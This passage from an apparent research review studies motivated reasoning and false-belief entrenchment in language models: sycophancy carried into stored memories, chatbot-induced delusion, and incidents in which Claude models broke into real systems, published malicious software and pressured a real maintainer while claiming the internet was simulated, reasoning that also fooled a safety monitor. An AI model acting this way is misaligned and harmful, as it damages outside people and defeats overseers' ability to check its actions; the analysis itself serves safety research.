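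The researchers then gave each model new questions and a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite of what its training had rewarded. For example, the model trained to comply with harmful requests was now supposed to consider the user's intent and the risks of answering. Over ten rounds of training, all five models followed their constitutions less and less.

Their written reasoning also changed, as the models increasingly reinterpreted the principles to fit the trained answer instead of rejecting them. One model, told to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff and played down the later one by writing "I may not even need it in a year". Another concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so help to fight racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated from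 1 to 5 how far each piece of reasoning seemed to work towards a fixed conclusion. Its ratings rose during the other models' training, and they were within one point of a researcher's own in 46 of 50 cases checked.

This is the clearest evidence that incentives have an effect. Models that started out identical and faced the same kind of choice argued for opposite options after receiving opposite rewards. A shortage of evidence or computing power can't explain that difference.

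The experiment doesn't show that the models wanted a reward when they gave their answers. No reward was available during the test, and a model that habitually recommended the safe option and then added whatever justification fit would produce the same text. The instructions also encouraged models to answer first and justify later, because in four of the settings they asked for the answer the model thought correct before asking it to work through the principles. When Howe and Carroll instead told models to follow the constitution rigorously, the models complied more often, but their compliance usually still fell as training went on.

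The results come from one small model, with a single run of each experiment and about 60 test questions per setting. All the training examples rewarded behaviour that the constitution opposed, which is much more extreme than ordinary training. The questions about risk and delay are about what to choose, so the experiment shows slanted justification rather than a false belief about the world. It does suggest how reward could protect such a belief. If training had rewarded the shop's agent for blaming the database, the agent might read the incident report and still find a reason to dismiss it.

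### Giving a model an identity

Researchers can also give a model a stake by assigning it a persona. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 that did this. Dash and colleagues assigned models traits such as a political affiliation and gender, and Cho and colleagues assigned an occupation and a goal. In both studies, the personas biased the models in ways that resembled human motivated reasoning.

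But a persona changes more than what the character stands to gain. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), models playing a physically disabled person scored on average 33% lower on reasoning tests than models playing an able-bodied person. The character gains nothing from these mistakes. The models made false assumptions about what a disabled person could do. A model that plays a Democrat and dismisses a Republican argument may similarly be imitating how it expects a Democrat to respond. An experimenter could test this by keeping the persona fixed and changing only what the character stands to gain.

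Pate and colleagues tested ten models without personas, using the materials from four political experiments on 8,558 people. In one experiment, participants who were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation agreed more with their party's position on an energy law. The researchers compared how each model's views varied across the experimental conditions with how people's views had varied, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The highest model average was 0.42, and most were below 0.27. Many comparisons were impossible because the models declined to answer too often, and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave too few answers for even one comparison.

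These models didn't reproduce the human pattern, but that is only weak evidence that they lack motives. A reminder of party loyalty is unlikely to affect a model that has no party. A better test would use cues connected to things that training rewarded, such as a user's approval or a passing grade.

### When a user's claim becomes a stored memory

Sycophancy can outlast a conversation if the agent writes down what the user said. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,600 tasks. In each, a user makes a claim during a five-turn chat, and the agent then answers three neutral questions in a new chat. Only the notes the agent chose to write carry over. In one task, the user says that discarding belongings is never right and recommends cataloguing and keeping everything. The agent saves this as a preference. When the user later asks for a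 decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method, the agent writes one that includes cataloguing every item as an instruction.

The researchers scored whether later answers sided with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. Across sixteen models and two agent programs, the average failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. The agents decided what to save, so they may have saved claims they were already more inclined to accept, but the gap was still 28.4 percentage points between runs of the same task. In a test with one model, a strong instruction against saving claims reduced the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3% in one program and from 36.5% to 29.9% in the other.

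The notes often made the claim look better supported than it was, as stored rumours did in *Manufactured Confidence*. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% the note omitted its source. Such a note can mislead even an agent that isn't sycophantic.

Newer models do much better. In one of the programs, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Developers have evidently found ways to reduce the effects of sycophancy, although *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate it. Among the newest models from four developers, however, the failure rate was still higher with a saved claim (40.8%) than without one (16.8%). Some of these failures may also be reasonable attempts to serve the user. In the decluttering example, the user runs a consulting business with the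 slogan "Preserve Your Past" and might want the guide to reflect that.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared stored memories with the conversations they came from. A simulated user expressed a misconception to an assistant, and a model later answered a related multiple-choice question. The model saw the question alone, with the full conversation, or with the memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from the conversation. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong option on questions it had answered correctly in an initial test without context.

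| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

A sycophantic model has at least as much opportunity to please the user when it sees the whole conversation, so the much higher rates with memories point to the relevance filter as the cause. Mem0 mostly extracts what the user said, so it tends to keep the misconception and lose the assistant's correction. On moral questions, the rate with Mem0 was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user and 42.1% when the assistant had argued back. It fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction, because the user's own words then contained the correction.

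Bensal and colleagues also replaced Mem0's memories with summaries of similar length that covered both speakers. The rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, so the choice of what to keep mattered more than the amount of text. When the user's original belief was right, memories often helped models correct wrong answers, as one would expect from a filter that preserves the user's view whether or not it is true.

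The effect on factual questions was only two or three percentage points. On moral questions, a model may have taken a remembered principle as a request to judge by the user's own values. The way the software introduces memories also contributed. Labelling the full conversation as memories raised the rate on moral questions from 12.6% with a minimal prompt to 21.4%.

Even with a good filter, a model may retrieve counter-evidence and still follow the user. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates this failure from failures of retrieval. In one of its five tasks, a user's memory conflicts with verified evidence. For example, the user may have a favourite laptop, while the specifications show that another laptop is better. With a memory system called LightMem, the small Qwen3-8B model received only the user's side in 89% of cases and got none of those right. With another system,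 A-Mem, it received both sides every time but was right in only 26% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, was right 83% of the time with A-Mem. Qwen3-8B therefore needed both better retrieval than LightMem provided and a better ability to weigh what it retrieved.

Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate helped with these conflicts but made it worse at tasks where it should have used the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 9.9 to 27.7 points, depending on the memory system.

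It is unclear why a model that has both sides follows the user's. It could be seeking approval, or it could give too much weight to any confident statement in its context. Attributing the same memory to a stranger, as BASIL does with opinions, would help distinguish these explanations. Approval may not explain everything, because in a study described in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, user profiles increased agreement the most, but random text with no information about the user also made some models more likely to agree.

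### The loop between user and chatbot

In a conversation, the user's beliefs also affect which evidence comes up. A user who suspects that a vaccine is dangerous asks about its dangers, gets an answer that supports the suspicion, and asks the next question with more confidence. Leung and Urminsky showed that people's beliefs can influence what they search for. *Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses* (2026) found that several families of open models tend to reinforce the premises in a user's question.

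*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this loop. The user starts undecided between a true hypothesis and a false one. In each round she states one of them, with probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then sees two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view she just stated, even if it has to invent evidence. The user updates her confidence using Bayes' rule but assumes the chatbot is impartial.

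Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis. This was very rare with an impartial chatbot but happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies raised the rate significantly.

Banning invented evidence reduced the problem without eliminating it, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic but reports only true evidence. If the user states the false view, the chatbot can support it unless both pieces of evidence favour the truth, so she sees support for the false view with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If she states the true view, she sees support for the false one only when both pieces favour it, which has a probability of 0.4², or 16%. With confidence p in the false view, her overall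 chance of seeing support for it is:

0.16 + 0.48p

This exceeds one half when p is above about 0.71. Above that value, the evidence she sees will on average make her more confident in the false view, even though every item is true and she reads each one correctly. The chatbot's selection of evidence is enough to cause this, whereas Rabin and Schrag's reasoner had to misread evidence.

In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how sycophantic it is. Chandra and colleagues found that this lowered her risk but did not eliminate it. The remaining risk should be small for an ideal reasoner. If she starts undecided and her assumptions about the chatbot are right on average, Bayes' rule implies that she will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. Real users may do worse. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusions grew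 during long chatbot conversations, both came to suspect that the chatbot was being sycophantic, but neither stopped believing it at that point.

Batista and Griffiths analysed a simpler case, in which the chatbot generates examples as if the user's stated hypothesis were true. They proved that the user's expected belief stays the same after each example, because the examples follow the distribution she already expects. But her actual belief keeps moving until she is nearly certain of some hypothesis. If she starts out 70% sure of a false hypothesis, she has a 70% chance of ending up convinced of it, however many examples she sees. A test based on the martingale property would detect no problem with her updating, because the fault is in the source of the examples.

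They tested this idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's number game. The rule was "all even numbers", and participants saw 2, 4, 6 followed by sequences from GPT-5.1. After each sequence they stated a guess and how confident they were. The researchers varied how the model chose its sequences:

| How the AI behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% |
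| Chose sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Received no special instructions | 5.9% |

The model's default behaviour increased people's confidence about as much as deliberately confirming their guesses did. The difference between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that contradicted it was not statistically significant, so the stronger result is the difference between random sequences and the default.

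A chatbot could produce that gap without seeking approval. Participants were no less likely to find the rule when the model was told to praise them than when it behaved as it did by default, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than flattery. The default examples may not even have been a response to the participant's guess, since 8, 10, 12 is an obvious sequence to show anyone after 2, 4, 6.

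## Documented cases of agents holding on to false beliefs

In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon using software that Joel Zhang, an independent developer, wrote for it. The agent kept a list of goals, and when false entries got into the list, it could pursue impossible aims for a long time. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the agent also tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. This was a demonstration, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from the false goals and how much from the long history. A group of incidents in 2026 had far worse consequences, and researchers have since re-run parts of them with the evidence changed.

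### Agents that took the real internet for a simulation

AI developers measure models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during such exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The instructions also didn't limit where the models could look for the data. As is normal in these tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

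Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, expecting the exercise's fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model of similar ability lost its practice target partway through its exercise, when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target, tested whether the internet was real, concluded that the internet was a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated organization's system. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work.

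Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but mistakenly thought it had permission. When Anthropic paused the run and asked, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to enter the system. Yet it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

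Opus 4.7's main fault was therefore that it never looked for counter-evidence. Anthropic tested this by adding a notice that forbade access to the system to one of the company's replies. The share of re-runs in which the model touched the real system fell from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 and the research model are harder cases because they received plenty of counter-evidence during their runs.

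### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), described the events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models had been given a false premise and believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they met were simulations. The main evidence that they believed this was their written reasoning, which kept referring to a simulation.

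A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a reckless willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic still accepted that the misleading instructions and the company's matching name had contributed.

The September assessment withdrew the July explanation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed. It now called the first fault "biased reasoning", meaning that the models read the evidence selectively, in ways that helped justify what they were doing.

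Further testing also undermined Anthropic's cautious suggestion, in the July account, that more advanced models respond better. Anthropic had based this on the research model stopping its attack after it recognized a real company. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### The same evidence with and without its context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the signs of a real system by showing separate instances each tool output from the incident in isolation. These instances interpreted 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. The acting model's written reasoning clearly did the same in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and didn't address the question in the remaining 27%.

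For the research model, Anthropic compared interpretations of evidence only from the period in which the model was debating whether the internet was real. Separate instances interpreted 66% of this evidence as pointing to the real internet. The acting model interpreted 31% that way, 38% as pointing to a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest.

The acting models had the counter-evidence in their context, and other copies of the same models could interpret it. But these gaps overstate the bias, because the other copies saw each output without the preceding context and had not been told to expect a simulation. Practice networks often include realistic details, so an agent told it is in one has some reason to discount a realistic page.

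The two groups also judged different things. A copy that sees one output can say whether that output is evidence for or against a simulation, while an agent in the middle of a task tends to write down what it believes overall. Suppose an agent begins with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation, then sees an output that is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should still be 96% sure that it is in a simulation, so it could reasonably call the output part of the simulation even though the output is evidence against one.

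Even a strong prior can't justify the agent's belief for the whole run, though. After four independent outputs of that kind, its belief in the simulation should fall to 28%. The agent could object that the outputs aren't independent, because a complete replica of the internet would produce all of them. This is an auxiliary hypothesis of the sort Gershman defends. But if only one exercise in a hundred contained a replica that good, a long series of perfectly realistic outputs would leave the agent with about even odds of being in a simulation, which is much too uncertain to justify releasing malicious software.

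Some of Mythos 5's arguments were also poor. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". According to Anthropic, it then decided that it was in a simulation partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. Real computers in 2026 also show that date, though it might surprise a model trained on older text. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

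To test how much of the gap comes from the prior, an experimenter could give fresh instances each output with the original instructions, including the statement about internet access, but without the acting model's later reasoning and actions. Both groups would have to answer the same question. If the 79% fell to nearly 1%, the instructions would explain the gap. If it stayed high, something during the run would be the cause, and the experimenter could find it by adding the earlier outputs and then the model's own reasoning.

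A second control would keep the instructions about internet access but ask the model to work out whether the network was live rather than break into it. If the model then interpreted the same outputs differently, that would suggest the goal was affecting its interpretation. Anthropic's assessment reports neither control.

### How the stated belief changed during the run

Some of Anthropic's other results are harder to attribute to a reasonable prior. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers at about action 70, shortly after it had committed to publishing the package. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400.

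The instructions stayed the same while signs of a real network accumulated. A model relying only on the instructions and the evidence should have become more confident that it was on the real internet. Instead, the model in this case expressed growing certainty that everything was simulated. The growing number of references to "the sim" in its own history may have influenced it, as wrong answers in the history did in *Pigeonholing*.

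The rate of acknowledgements also changed sharply after each compaction, when a summary replaced the model's history. It dropped to near zero after the first, at about action 870. After the second, at about action 1,690, it jumped to about 40% and then settled at around 30%. A summary gives the model no new information about the network, so these changes suggest that its answers depended heavily on how its past was worded. Anthropic notes the changes but doesn't explain why they went in opposite directions. Comparing the two summaries, or swapping them between the two points, would be a simple way to find out.

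Acknowledgements of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Acknowledgements were slightly less common just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%), which is only weak evidence of rationalization.

In some cases, the model admitted a small risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission and claimed to be certain it was in a simulation in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

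The challenge contained no evidence about the network, so by the martingale property the estimate shouldn't have moved in a predictable direction. Part of the fall may be a selection effect, since Anthropic asked this question only after the model had admitted some risk, and a lower answer often follows an unusually high one. But the exchange also shows how a model can justify continuing with its plan. This model had said that it wouldn't take the step if the target were real, and lowering the probability let it continue without contradicting itself.

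### Clearer evidence changed what the model said

To test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the network was simulated, Anthropic edited the tool outputs to make the network look either more real or more fake, then resampled from two early points in the transcript. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, it said that the target might be real in about 88% of re-runs with the more realistic evidence, up from about 11%. The share of re-runs in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one re-run, the model wrote that it was looking at the real repository "or a very complete simulation" and continued.

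This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, and it also changes how we should understand the false belief's role. The belief wasn't fully locked in at this stage, because Mythos 5 could read the evidence and adjust what it said. But the adjustment had no detectable effect on what it did next. At five similar moments in the original transcript, the model wrote that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, though none of them involved a harmful action.

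A model that says a target "might be real" may still think it probably isn't. If so, its action could reflect a high tolerance for risk, which Anthropic counts as recklessness, rather than a biased estimate. Rigoli's model also separates how probable a hypothesis is from whether it is worth acting on. An experimenter could separate the two here by asking the model in every re-run how likely the target is to be real, and checking how high that probability had to be before the model stopped.

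Mythos 5 did behave differently when Anthropic added a line to a tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In these re-runs, it never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Stated belief had a larger effect on the research model. Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it had originally stopped, adding a sentence to the start of its reasoning. The model stopped in every re-run when the sentence stated that the environment was real, and never stopped when it stated that the environment was simulated. It also never stopped when Anthropic left the reasoning alone but replaced the real company's name or other identifying details with fictional ones. For this model, the false belief seems to have helped keep the attack going.

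In 75% of Anthropic's replays of the period of debate, the research model again mistakenly concluded that it was in a simulation. Some of the evidence did point that way, including replies that arrived implausibly fast. Anthropic then told the model that it had accepted the evidence for a simulation and explained away the rest, and asked whether that was biased. The model conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of them it switched to the view that the internet was real. These concessions are weak evidence of bias, since the question suggested the answer and a sycophantic model would have agreed with it.

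### Reminders and a way to stop

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going mainly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message came last in the context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. That rate fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns followed the message, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Without the message, the model never stopped.

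The fall from 90% to 40% may exaggerate how quickly a reminder wears off. The turns after the reminder seem to come from the original run, in which the model had not received one. If so, the edited history shows the model continuing for three turns after being told to stop, which could encourage it to keep going. In a real run, the model could stop as soon as it saw the reminder. A better measure of forgetting would let the model write its own turns after the reminder, on harmless work, before it had an opportunity to cause harm.

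The reminder also contained no information about whether the network was real, so this example shows that recent text can override a plan, but not that it corrects a false belief.

The research model behaved very differently when Anthropic changed its instructions to let it end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible, as long as it gave a valid reason. In re-runs that started when the model discovered that its target was gone, it abandoned the task within four turns every time. In re-runs that started when it was debating whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns 40% of the time.

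In another set of re-runs without that option, Anthropic gave the research model only unambiguous signs that its targets were on the real internet. The model read the signs correctly and never attacked those targets, but it always began looking for others that might be simulated. An agent that keeps searching until it finds an acceptable target will eventually accept one by mistake.

These results fit a drive to complete the task, one of the candidate motives discussed earlier. But they only show an effect on actions, and a motive that distorts belief should also affect how the model reads evidence. Anthropic could check this by repeating the period of debate with the exit available. If the model then read closer to 66% of the evidence as real, instead of 31%, the pressure to finish would have been biasing its interpretation.

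### Signs of doubt inside the model

Anthropic also looked for a hidden belief in Mythos 5's activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. One tool uses a model trained to describe these activations in ordinary language. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the written reasoning referred to a simulation, the description suggested that something was real. A second tool measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. It detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation and 8.2% in similar sentences on other matters.

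Both results are weak, because the first tool can produce made-up content and the second difference is small. Anthropic also found descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" in 4% of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions. But in those answers the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the descriptions may only summarize the text. Anthropic calls the evidence inconclusive on its own and found no sign in the written reasoning that the model knew it was being misleading.

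Whatever Mythos 5 believed, its reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that checks recorded runs for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in the transcript when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Checks on an agent can therefore fail to correct a false belief if the checker accepts the agent's account of where it is.

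### A separate investigation by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its tests of Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person. It described the people involved as simulated.

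Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, re-ran this incident with simulated tools. To the compacted summary from just before the attack, they added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every re-run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 re-runs.

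This gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models tested and matches Anthropic's finding. Mythos 5's response to Anthropic's single line about a live host looks inconsistent with the gap, but Anthropic put that line in the latest tool output. The AISI researchers put theirs in a summary that still contained the attack plan, then gave the model up to 50 turns to act.

The gap can arise without a motive, because nothing in the task prompts the model to consider whether the maintainer is real, as a direct question does. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any reasoning about real-world harm. An agent may therefore have the right information in its context and never connect it with what it is doing, like the investor in the model by Akerlof and colleagues.

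Järviniemi and colleagues base their case for motivated reasoning on 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models made about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a person who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

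A strong prior could also produce this one-sidedness, because an answer that defends a conclusion will mostly contain arguments for it, however the model reached it. Errors that favored the opposite conclusion when the model could finish its task only by treating the maintainer as real would be better evidence of a motive. The researchers think the motive is probably to complete assigned tasks, but they call their evidence about its origin indirect because they lack information about the model's training.

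METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to transcripts and staff, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts. By early December 2026, METR had published no findings from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review published in October, relied only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it is not an independent check of the incidents. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check its interpretation of that run.

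### Training and newer models

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in Mythos 5's training. It used a language model to look for milder cases, in which a model in training recognized a rule and then justified not following it. Across five models, between 1.7% and 4.1% of training episodes contained such reasoning. Most commonly, the model decided that the tests wouldn't check whether it had followed the rule. The rates didn't rise as training went on, so Anthropic concludes that training doesn't seem to reward biased reasoning directly. The rates could still have risen on particular kinds of task.

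In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes came mostly from computer tasks in which a fault had removed the intended solution. The model was right that the websites in them were fake. Anthropic suggests that training in so many artificial environments may lead models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. This assumption would be a learned prior that is accurate in training but wrong on the real internet, and a model would need no motive to hold it.

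Another experiment suggests that a tendency to push for completion may contribute. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are impossible to complete legitimately and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. To measure their effect, it continued training from a midpoint of Mythos 5's training with a wider set of such alignment tasks.

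It then tested the models on twelve simulated scenarios that tend to produce biased reasoning, running each five times. Another model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the final Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with more alignment tasks. The lower score with more alignment tasks would be expected if pressure to finish had been biasing the reasoning, because rewarding a model for accepting failure removes a reason to argue that an obstacle isn't real. But the extra tasks may also have taught general caution, and the comparison involves only one additional training run.

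Newer Claude models score better on the same evaluation. The table shows their average scores alongside results from two simulated hacking tests. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, while the AISI researchers counted attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Biased-reasoning score | Severe harm in Anthropic's test | Attempted delivery in AISI's test |
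|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 4.6 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 4 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1.7 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 was by far the most harmful of these models, but its reasoning was no more biased than that of Opus 4.8, so biased reasoning alone can't explain why it did so much more harm. This agrees with the resampling results, in which changing Mythos 5's statements about the network didn't change its actions. The rates also depend heavily on the set-up, as the large differences between the two hacking tests show, and Anthropic's automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour.

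It is unclear how much the newer models have improved. In Anthropic's test, they did severe harm only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. In the AISI test, Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning its willingness to behave as intended. Later Claude models raised this possibility much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this may be why they behaved better. Suspecting a test can make a model more willing to attack if it thinks the test is a hacking exercise, or less willing if it thinks its conduct is being checked. Neither response shows what the model would do if it met evidence that its surroundings were real.

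## Methods for detecting entrenchment

Anthropic and AISI started from known incidents, so they knew which belief was false and which evidence should have corrected it. In most of an agent's work, nobody knows either of these things. Some researchers have therefore looked for signs of entrenchment that they can detect in the beliefs themselves, without knowing the truth. Others change the evidence and see whether the agent responds as it should.

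### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues based their test on the martingale property, the rule that a Bayesian's present belief doesn't predict which way it will move. They collect many pairs of beliefs, one from before some reasoning and one from after it, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, which should be close to zero for a Bayesian in a large sample. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which is entrenchment. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, as if the reasoner overreacted to what it had just learned.

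Suppose the shop's agent investigates four separate faults and considers the database a possible cause of each. Its prior beliefs that the database is the cause are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and these beliefs then change by −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06. The change rises by 0.04 for each increase of 0.2 in the prior, so the slope M is 0.04/0.2, or 0.2. Four cases could easily produce this slope by chance, so a real test needs far more.

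He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the main tests, the models reasoned step by step before answering (chain of thought). A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

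The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt. It averaged 0.103 on the opinions, 0.086 on the papers and 0.037 on the forecasts. These slopes are for a single step of reasoning, so the drift over a whole answer could be larger. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong barely changed the average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

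Another prompt told the models to argue only for what they already believed and never to hint at the opposite view. The average score was only 0.082, much lower than one would expect from that instruction. All three negative scores came from this prompt, on the questions about papers. Perhaps those models took such an extreme position in their first step that later steps could only soften it. The published average for the papers seems to count these negative scores as positive. With the correct signs, it would be about 0.057.

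On the forecasts, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to be less accurate. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Chain-of-thought set-ups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those near 0.04 did worse. There are few data points, however, because each one is a whole set-up rather than a single question. The researchers could not establish the link between Martingale Score and accuracy on the papers.

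None of the models could search for evidence, so the study shows drift while models reason about information they already have. It can't show whether an agent's searches add to the drift.

### How the score can mislead

A positive slope can come from good reasoning. Suppose a model's first answers are too cautious, so that events it rates at 40% happen 30% of the time and events it rates at 60% happen 70% of the time. Reasoning that corrected this would, on average, lower the first group's ratings by 10 points and raise the second group's by the same amount. The slope would be 1, about ten times the average on the opinion questions. The martingale violation in this case comes from the miscalibrated first answers, which the reasoning corrects.

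The link with accuracy suggests that this isn't the whole explanation for the forecasts, because set-ups that repaired cautious answers should have become more accurate. The opinions, which had the highest scores, can't be checked this way because they have no agreed right answers.

It is also unclear whose beliefs He and colleagues measured. They asked the judging model, GPT-4o, for its own probability as an independent observer, including one before it had read any of the reasoning, so part of the slope may show how GPT-4o responds to an argument. Its ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of other models and two people, but raters can agree without matching the belief of the model that wrote the text.

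Random error pushes the slope down. If one reading of a belief happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower even if the belief hasn't changed. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the size of this effect. For a perfectly rational agent, the measured slope in a large sample is:

−σ² / (V + σ²)

Here V is the variance of the true prior beliefs across cases and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the beliefs and 0.1 for the errors, the slope is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2, and a rational agent appears to overreact. The same error can hide real entrenchment. In a large sample with the same pattern as the four faults above, it would reduce the true slope of 0.2 to zero.

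Akke and colleagues correct for this by using the belief from one step earlier:

corrected M = Cov(next change, previous belief) / Cov(present belief, previous belief)

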